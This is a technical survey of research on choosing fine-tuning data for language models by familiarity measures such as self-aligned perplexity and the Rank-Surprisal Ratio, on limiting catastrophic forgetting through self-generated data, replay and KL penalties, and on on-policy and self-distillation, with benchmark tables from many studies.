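Perplexity can be low for text that the model would rarely write. Repetitive text is an example, because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. On ECQA, Mistral 7B gave deliberately redundant responses a perplexity of 4.9 and direct GPT-4 answers a perplexity of 5.6. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, therefore define familiarity as the average similarity $s$ between a candidate response $\hat{y}$ and the answers the model would give:

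$$F(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y, \hat{y})$$

If $s$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the sum reduces to the probability of $\hat{y}$. Plain likelihood therefore leaves out the probability of every other way the model might express the same solution.

Nobody can compute this sum over all possible answers, so the researchers approximate it with *self-aligned perplexity*. The target model first answers a small sample of questions, usually 50. To score a candidate response to question $i$, a program puts the model's own answer to question $i+1$ in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style, and computes the candidate's perplexity in that context:

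$$\varphi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x_i,\, y_{i+1},\, \hat{y}_{<t})\right)$$

The answer is to a different question so that it shows the model's style without revealing the solution. The developer averages the scores for each combination of generator and prompt, then uses the combination with the lowest average to write the full training set.

For Mistral on GSM8K, choosing by lowest plain perplexity would have selected Claude's direct answers (1.96) over step-by-step ones (2.09), but training on the step-by-step answers gave better results (62.7% against 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity ranked them correctly, at 2.26 for step-by-step and 2.45 for direct. Choosing by self-aligned perplexity gave a modest overall gain, averaging 64.2% over all tasks and target models, compared with 63.0% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for always using Claude's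 direct answers. On tasks where more training data helped noticeably, its rank correlation with the actual results was only about 0.42, though this was still better than training the model on 100 examples of each strategy and comparing the results, which reached at most 0.36.

### Familiar text carries less information

A response can also be too familiar to the model, because training on a token that is already likely changes the model little, as in the two-answer example. A response full of tokens that the model would almost never choose changes it much more, but the model may be unable to use them, as with some of the small models trained on long reasoning traces.

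Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, look for responses between these extremes. Their *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* (RSR) uses two measurements of each token. Surprisal is the negative log-probability. Rank is the token's position when the model sorts its vocabulary from most to least likely, so the most likely token has rank 1. The ratio for a whole response is

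$$\text{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(\text{rank}(y_t),\, 100\big)}{\sum_t -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and lower values are better. The cap of 100 stops a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. A response scores well if its tokens have low probability but few others rank above them, which happens when the model considers several continuations plausible and the response takes one of the less usual ones.

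For a simple example, suppose that all the tokens in a response have the same probability and rank.

| Response | Token probability | Rank | Perplexity | Surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.2 |
| Foreign | 0.01 | 30 | 100 | 4.61 | 6.5 |

GRAPE would rank the routine response first. RSR would rank the unusual one first and the routine one second, because the model would learn so little from the routine one. Both would rank the foreign response last.

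Yang and colleagues tested the ratio by training five base models on reasoning traces from each of 11 generators, all for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B and six of the generators.

| Generator | Average surprisal | RSR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3% |
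| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8% |
| Magistral Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

Magistral's traces were the least surprising but gave the second-worst results, ahead of only gpt-oss-20B's. RSR put only one pair out of order, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Super. Over all 11 generators and five target models, its rank correlation with the trained models' accuracy averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for surprisal, 0.53 for trace length and 0.23 for the generator's own accuracy. However, the correlation fell to about 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap, and Yang and colleagues have no theory for choosing the cap.

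They also used the ratio to choose one trace per problem from a pool of 33. The five target models then averaged 51.3%, compared with 45.1% when traces were chosen for the lowest surprisal and 44.0% when they were chosen at random. Four of the five models did better with the mixture of traces chosen by the ratio than with traces from any single generator.

Generating thousands of traces from every candidate takes a lot of compute, so another test used only 200 from each of six generators. The researchers took the two generators that RSR ranked highest for each target model and looked up the accuracy after full training. The average was 48.3%, close to the 48.7% for the best possible choices and well above the 45.6% for choosing by surprisal. But the reported accuracies show that RSR ranked the same generator, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, first for all five target models, and it was the best choice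 for three of them. The test shows that RSR can find a good generator from a small sample, but it is weaker evidence that RSR can match generators to individual models.

### When the less likely response wins

GRAPE trained its models for a single pass over the data. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* that longer training can reverse GRAPE's result. They collected solutions to 12,000 MATH problems from Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, trained models on either the most or the least likely solution to each problem, and averaged the scores over ten tests.

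| Target model | Most likely, 1 pass | Least likely, 1 pass | Most likely, 5 passes | Least likely, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.8% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.9% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

After one pass over the training data, the likely solutions gave better results for every model. After five passes, the unlikely solutions were slightly better for the two largest models. With them, the 7B model scored higher on six of the ten tests and the 8B model on nine. The smaller models often produced repetitive text after training on unlikely solutions.

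Dang, Just and Jia illustrate their explanation with linear classifiers. If the target model starts with parameters $w_0$ and the generator has parameters $w_*$, training on the generator's labels moves the target model to

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that the training data reveal and the target model can represent. Unlikely responses reveal more of the difference, but a small model may be unable to represent what they reveal. This fits the table, although it does not predict the size at which the advantage should change sides.

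The reversal is small, at 1.0 and 1.5 points. Each figure also uses the best of 20 checkpoints from the five passes for each test, which exaggerates the scores of runs that fluctuate a lot. The models also differ in more than size, since the 7B model specialises in mathematics and the 4B and 8B models belong to a newer generation. It is more certain that the gap narrowed with further training for all five models.

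### Selecting among correct answers

Likely responses may also be correct more often, so a fair test of familiarity should hold correctness fixed. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), nine generators answered the same mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the problems that all nine answered correctly. The generators' accuracy still did not reliably predict which one would produce the best target model. So something other than the share of wrong answers must make some generators' responses more useful than others'.

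Hu and colleagues look for it in the size of the update that a response would cause. They estimate this from a single run of the target model, without computing gradients:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the average surprisals of the answer and the question, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of the model's internal representations of their tokens, with each representation scaled to length 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A low score requires a fairly likely answer, but the score should also count against repetitive text, because $\lVert \mu_A \rVert$ shrinks when the tokens' representations point in different directions. The method picks at random from the lowest-scoring 20% of candidates and rescores them between rounds of training.

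With up to 30 candidate answers per mathematics problem, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 52.4 on six tests when trained on answers chosen by this method and 40.4 when trained on those chosen by RSR. Scoring by surprisal alone, without the representations, gave worse results on MATH. RSR did well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but they trained base models on long traces from reasoning models, whereas Hu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on answers of at most 4,096 tokens, many from conventional generators. RSR may not work as well for such answers, but no one has tested which difference matters.

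Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start from the same quantity and reach nearly the opposite rule. They prefer traces for which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would fall fastest in relative terms, a rate they measure as

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \rVert^2}{\mathcal{L}}$$

so for a given loss, a larger gradient counts in a trace's favour. Maximising $\rho$ alone would put all the weight on one trace, so the method penalises selections that stray too far from the full pool. Yu and colleagues report that it beats other selection methods, as Hu and colleagues do for theirs. Fast learning and small updates cannot both be the general criterion, so at least one of the scores probably works for reasons that its derivation does not capture.

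### Models with similar training data

Models trained on similar text assign high probability to each other's writing, and they may also share facts, habits and ways of setting out a solution. Low perplexity could therefore indicate that a generator is closely related to the target model without being the reason its responses work. This affects the reversal that Dang, Just and Jia found, because all the target models in their main experiment were Qwen models. The most likely solutions probably came mostly from Qwen2.5 72B and the least likely mostly from Gemma, so selecting by likelihood may have amounted to selecting a generator.

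*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's summaries of legal opinions were better training data than summaries by GPT-5-mini or human experts, and attributes this to their lower perplexity. The perplexity of the Qwen summaries fell from 19.3 for the smallest target model to 9.7 for the largest. But the target models also belonged to the Qwen family, which could also explain the result.

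Comparing generators on a task with no problem to solve is one way to separate wording from problem-solving. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate generator rephrase the same questions and measures the target model's average loss on the rephrased questions. The generators with the lowest loss also produced the best reasoning data, which suggests that familiar wording matters apart from the difficulty of the reasoning. Kinship between the generator and the target model could still explain the result, since a related generator would probably also phrase questions in a familiar way.

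Yang and colleagues' results show that traces from a related model are not necessarily the best ones to train on. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.7% after training on traces from Nemotron Super, which NVIDIA built from a Llama model, and 28.2% after training on traces from the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It scored only 15.2% with traces from gpt-oss-120B, which belongs to an unrelated family, but 28.1% with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

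## Does training on its own wording protect a model's existing abilities?

The selection methods above aim to help a model learn a new task. Training on responses close to the model's own writing may also do less damage to its other abilities. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities while a model trains on something new. Researchers measure it by testing the model on tasks outside the training data, both before and after fine-tuning. The lost facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are one example, but a model can also become worse at following instructions, writing code or refusing dangerous requests.

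*InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on factual questions whose answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own responses to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the median response on IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The researchers hypothesize that the models learned to answer tersely, which badly harms instruction-following and written-out reasoning but affects stored knowledge much less.

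Training responses differ from what the model would have written partly in ways that relate to the task and partly in length, tone and layout. Learning these stylistic differences can change the model's responses to prompts that have nothing to do with the task. Using training responses in the model's own wording should remove most of the stylistic differences.

### Rewriting the reference answers

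Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with *rewriting self-distillation*. The target model receives an instruction and its reference answer $y$, along with the direction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For mathematics problems, a program then compares the final answer in the rewritten response $\tilde{y}$ with the reference. The training target is

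$$\tilde{y}' = \begin{cases} \tilde{y} & \text{if the final answers match} \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, and the prompt no longer contains the reference. The fallback keeps the original wording in the data for problems that the model could not restate correctly, which are probably the harder ones.

Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers trained separate copies on function calls (OpenFunctions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (MagiCoder). In the table, HumanEval is a programming test. The jailbreak column shows how often the model refused harmful requests that came with text designed to defeat refusals. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model.

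| Training data | Targets | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval | Refusals under jailbreak | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | Original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
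| MagiCoder | Original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| MagiCoder | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

The rewritten targets taught the new task about as well as the originals and did less damage to the model's other abilities. They didn't prevent all of the damage, since training on rewritten MagiCoder answers still cut the function-call score from 19.6 to 8.0, and rewritten GSM8K answers still weakened refusals. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap between scores of 9.8 and 15.2 is nine problems.

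The win rates changed most. The model won 23% of comparisons after training on the original GSM8K solutions and 67% after training on rewritten ones. GSM8K solutions are short, so the low win rate may be the same effect that *InstructReplay* describes. Training on the original MagiCoder answers raised the win rate, which shows that text the model didn't write does not always make it worse at conversation. Scores on MMLU and four other tests of general knowledge and common sense hardly changed with either original or rewritten responses, so most of the loss was in how the model responded.

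Fine-tuning made the model less safe even when the training data were harmless. It refused 53% of harmful requests under jailbreak after training on the original Alpaca responses, compared with 86% after training on its own rewrites of them. Rewriting helped less with a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Training it on OpenFunctions reduced its GSM8K score from 81.6 to 77.8 with the original responses and to 79.5 with the rewritten ones.

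### Distance from the starting model

If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original distribution, a measure of that distance should predict forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for such a measure in *RL's Razor* after comparing SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses from the current model and scores each against the others. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT did.

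Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers used a toy problem to look for the cause. A small network learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. It had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot.

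The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the toy problem. A developer can also compute the KL divergence without any data from the old tasks.

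Filtering a model's own responses for correctness keeps this kind of distance small. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.5 and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Sampling from the model and discarding A leaves B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. The KL divergence of this filtered distribution from the model's original one is $\log(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$. A dataset containing only C is equally correct, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the filtered distribution has the smallest divergence of any fully correct distribution.

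The proof is about $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which puts the new distribution $q$ first, but the divergence that best predicts forgetting puts the starting model first. In the toy problem, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well (93% and 96%), so the difference may matter little in practice.

GRPO differs from SFT in that it uses on-policy responses and pushes the model away from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four objectives.

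| Objective | Source of responses | Uses wrong responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | Fixed external data | Yes | High |
| SFT | Fixed external data | No | High |

How much the model forgot varied with the source of the responses. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at every step, so the reduction in forgetting does not require any other feature specific to reinforcement learning.

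Off-policy data can also protect existing abilities if it stays close enough to the original model's outputs. In the toy problem, the researchers calculated the fully correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result.

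### Drawing samples once or repeatedly

A developer would prefer to sample responses from the target model once and then run ordinary SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that this is often not enough to protect existing abilities. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three tasks (IFEval, MMLU or Countdown) and tested them on the other two, as well as on MATH and two safety tests. To build the self-generated training data, they sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and kept every correct one. They compared SFT on this data with SFT on correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B and with GRPO. The table shows the average drop on the other tasks, in points.

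| Model and new task | Own samples, drawn once | Llama 3.3 70B responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

The model's own samples caused less forgetting than the 70B model's responses in three cases and more in the other three. Drawing new samples from the current model at the start of every pass worked much better. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way forgot little or nothing, and their accuracy on the new task was about the same as with the 70B model's responses, or higher. Models trained with GRPO also forgot little, even without its usual penalty for moving away from the initial model, except for Llama models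 trained on IFEval.

These results agree with *RL's Razor* about on-policy data but give less support to its use of KL divergence to predict forgetting. Across all models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. That figure pools tasks whose divergences differ by a factor of hundreds, which would weaken any simple correlation. Comparing the two SFT columns row by row avoids that problem, and in four of the six rows the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise.

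Yang and colleagues also had the initial model write its targets once, yet they found a clear benefit. Filtering probably does not explain the difference, because both groups checked final answers, and Yang and colleagues kept the original text when a rewrite failed, which should have increased forgetting. A more likely reason is that the groups used different baselines. Yang and colleagues replaced answers that were often terse or in an unusual format. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chat model wrote both sets of responses, so switching to the target model's own wording changed the responses less. IFEval, where responses vary most in form, is also where training on their own samples helped both models.

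The amount of training also differed. Yang and colleagues usually trained on a few thousand examples at most, using LoRA, and found that forgetting grew with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 to 13,000 prompts per task, with up to five responses to each. They also included general knowledge in their average, while Yang and colleagues saw most of their gains in conversation and safety. Nobody has run both procedures on the same tasks with the same amount of training.

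### The learning rate

How much a model forgets also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own samples at one-tenth the learning rate, it forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, had more success by also reducing the batch size, the number of examples in each update, so that the model took more but smaller steps. They repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, where SFT of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU had lowered performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. With the new settings, SFT on the same kind of off-policy data matched GRPO's accuracy and caused essentially no forgetting.

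In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, the gentler training settings scored 9.3 points higher on earlier abilities and 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. A developer who chose settings only by new-task accuracy would have chosen the harsher ones and might have blamed SFT for the forgetting.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn from off-policy data without forgetting, but it doesn't show that the source of the data is irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues found that demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees a demonstration guides the model's own responses, kept earlier abilities over a wider range of settings. *RL's Razor* also compared the best trade-offs from many settings and found that reinforcement learning still did better, most clearly where new-task accuracy was highest. On chemistry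 and tool use, SFT fell behind mostly as it approached that maximum, which is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' advice not to pursue the last point of accuracy.

### Why a model's own samples can do harm

Chen and colleagues filtered their samples for correctness, which adds a training signal. Without a filter, samples drawn at temperature 1 should give an average gradient of zero at the first step. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts from Tulu 3 at temperature 1, then trained it on the unfiltered answers. The model's IFEval score fell at every learning rate large enough to be practical.

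The company suggests two causes: sampling noise in each finite batch, and stored answers that go stale as the model changes.

The two-answer model from the first section, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, shows how these causes interact. Suppose a batch contains only A and moves A's probability to 0.69. The remaining stored samples are still 60% A, so the average push on A's logit is now $0.6 - 0.69 = -0.09$, back towards the starting point. Fresh samples from the changed model would be 69% A and would give no such correction. In this example, stale samples therefore pull the model back towards its starting point, and the damage comes from sampling noise that this pull is too weak to undo.

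The stored answers also correct a language model only on the text they contain, and the changed model may generate text that they don't cover. As the learning rate decayed towards zero, Qwen3-32B's score stopped falling but did not recover, which would be expected if smaller steps add less noise but also pull the model back less strongly.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about noise. They added *replay* to fine-tuning, which mixes text that represents the model's earlier abilities into the new training data. If the starting model writes that text, the ordinary loss on it has the same average gradient as a direct penalty on the forward KL divergence from the starting model. The ordinary loss is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the KL penalty compares the probabilities of every token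 in the vocabulary. In a small model fine-tuned on mathematical text, the KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and the ordinary loss on sampled text was only slightly worse.

They then taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that starts a document and let it write. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to this text or to public pre-training text that the model had not written. Training on the public text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Who wrote the text matters under the ordinary loss because the text itself is the target, but not under the KL penalty, where the targets are the starting model's probabilities.

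Replay cannot protect a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that, even with the penalty, it could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) tests replay in Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters. Each model writes both the questions and the answers for a list of tasks, and the paper finds that replay can also protect abilities that are not on the list.

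Thinking Machines also found that a model's own samples help when the training data includes more disruptive material. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, with or without chat responses the model had written itself. In a final stage, the trained model wrote responses to chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B scored every token.

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
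|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% own chat responses | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat responses prevented most of the loss on IFEval, and responses from Qwen3-8B worked better than those from the larger Qwen3-32B. But no mixture kept the original score, even one with only chat responses. The final stage recovered most of the remaining loss. It used on-policy text and kept the original model as a fixed target, so training could correct the student's random drift.

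### Staying close at every token

A rewritten answer may still not match the model's own wording. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewritten solutions to MATH problems copied phrases from the reference, and did so more on harder problems. Some unlikely tokens in the rewritten text corrected the model's reasoning, while others only imitated the reference's style.

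Their method, Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation, is meant to keep only the corrections. At each position, a copy of the model that has been given the reference answer proposes its six most likely tokens. The method writes the highest-ranked of these to which the model, without the reference, gives a probability above 0.2. If none qualifies, it writes the copy's first choice, since that token may be a correction the model needs. For example, if the copy's first choice is "factors", to which the unaided model gives 0.05, and its second is "is", at 0.6, the method writes "is". Only solutions with correct final answers are used for training.

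The share of tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.4 fell from 10.6% with plain rewriting to 4.1%. The table shows accuracy on MATH and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Target model | Test | Before training | Plain rewriting | Distribution-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 36.0% | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MBPP | 47.0% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 63.0% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
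| Qwen3-4B | MBPP | 61.4% | 53.2% | 63.2% |

Plain rewriting made Qwen3-4B worse at programming, the task it was training on, and the new method reversed that. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a remedy for forgetting, but they tested the model only on tasks it was trained on. They also did not compare against ordinary SFT on the reference answers, so it is unclear whether rewriting hurt programming more than training on those answers would have.

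Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave the reference answer as it is and soften the targets. A teacher copy of the model, which sees the whole reference answer $y$ in its prompt, gives probabilities for the next token at every position, and the student learns to match them without seeing the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

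For example, where the reference has "weight", the teacher may also give some probability to "mass", while ordinary SFT would treat "mass" as an error. The teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's during training. The table covers two new tasks, tool use and questions about news from after the models' training. For each, it gives accuracy on the new task and the average over five general tests.

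| Target model and new task | General tests before | SFT, new task | SFT, general tests | Soft targets, new task | Soft targets, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool use | 64.4 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tool use | 66.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, news | 64.4 | 36.8 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 66.0 | 48.3 | 60.5 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

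The soft targets helped more with learning than with forgetting. Across all the models tested on these two tasks, they changed the general average by between −0.3 and +1.4 points compared with SFT, an improvement Zhu and colleagues call modest. Measurements on the tool-use data suggest it was small because, at positions where the teacher was uncertain about the reference token, soft targets preserved only slightly more of the starting model's predictions than SFT did. The starting model gave 88% of the probability at those positions to its five most likely tokens. Those same tokens received 5% after SFT and 10% after training on soft targets. Zhu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both methods in each comparison, so tuning each method for retention could remove part of the remaining difference.

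## Can a model that has seen the answer teach itself?

In Zhu and colleagues' method, a copy of the model acted as the teacher and saw the reference answer, but the student still trained on text it had not written. If the teacher instead scores a response that the student just wrote, training becomes on-policy and can correct the student's own mistakes. In 2026, researchers disagreed over whether seeing the answer makes a copy of the student a good enough teacher for this.

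### Scoring the student's own response

*On-policy distillation* began with a separate, larger teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, have the student write a response $y$ of $n$ tokens. The teacher then reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The loss is the average difference between the two models:

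$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. Training treats the sampled response as fixed and adjusts only the student's probabilities along it.

Suppose that the student has written "7 × 8 =" and that only three next tokens are possible.

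| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push on the student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 56 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The divergence at this position is about 0.83 nats, and the push on each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the student samples "54", SFT on its response would make that mistake more likely, while distillation would make it less likely. The teacher also scores whatever the student writes after "54", so the student can learn to recover from the error.

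Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. Compared with earlier distillation methods, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students had been through SFT first, because the teacher can give useful feedback only on reasonably good text.

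### Learning from an imperfect expert

More recent theory weakens the usual explanation for this advantage, which is that errors compound when a model trains only on an expert's text. If the expert makes no mistakes and the student can represent its behaviour, SFT is already close to optimal, however long the responses are.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, therefore consider an expert that does make mistakes. At each token, it follows the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution $\nu$:

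$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

The student tries to match $\pi^*$ but can learn only from $\pi_\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, only about one in 23,000 responses reaches 1,000 tokens without the expert drawing from the noise, so a fixed dataset contains very few examples of how to continue a long, correct beginning. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of responses needed grows exponentially with their length. When the student writes the text and the expert only labels each position, a bad label does not affect the text that follows, and the number needed grows at most with the square of the length.

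The experiments support a new variant of on-policy distillation more than the standard method. The student in this variant writes its most likely token at each step instead of sampling. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and once it did, it wrote random tokens from then on. The variant reached perfect accuracy, while SFT and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing.

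On GSM8K, a Gemma student with 270 million parameters learned from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher solved 60% of the problems when sampled at temperature 1, and every on-policy method clearly beat SFT. At temperature 4, the teacher solved none, and the student learned only with the variant that used reverse KL divergence. The student's small size may also have contributed to the result at temperature 1, because it probably could not reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly.

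### Replacing the teacher with a copy of the student

A copy of the student can serve as the teacher if its prompt contains *privileged context*, information missing from the student's prompt. The teacher's probabilities are then $p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})$, where $c$ is the context and $\bar\theta$ are the copy's weights. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to the fact that it gives feedback on every token, needs no second model, and trains the student on text the student generates. As with any training on a model's own responses, the initial signal has to come from a difference, in this case between the two copies' prompts or the way they are run.

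Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced *demonstration-conditioned self-distillation*. The teacher sees an expert's response to the same question, followed by an instruction to write a response of its own. Its weights are a moving average of the student's. The researchers interpret the effect of the demonstration on each token as a reward:

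$$r_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With the probabilities in the example above, the reward would be $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$ for "56" and $\log(0.05/0.6) \approx -2.5$ for "54". Maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, but minimising the forward KL divergence worked better in practice. The argument assumes that a model that has seen a demonstration behaves like the best policy close to the current one.

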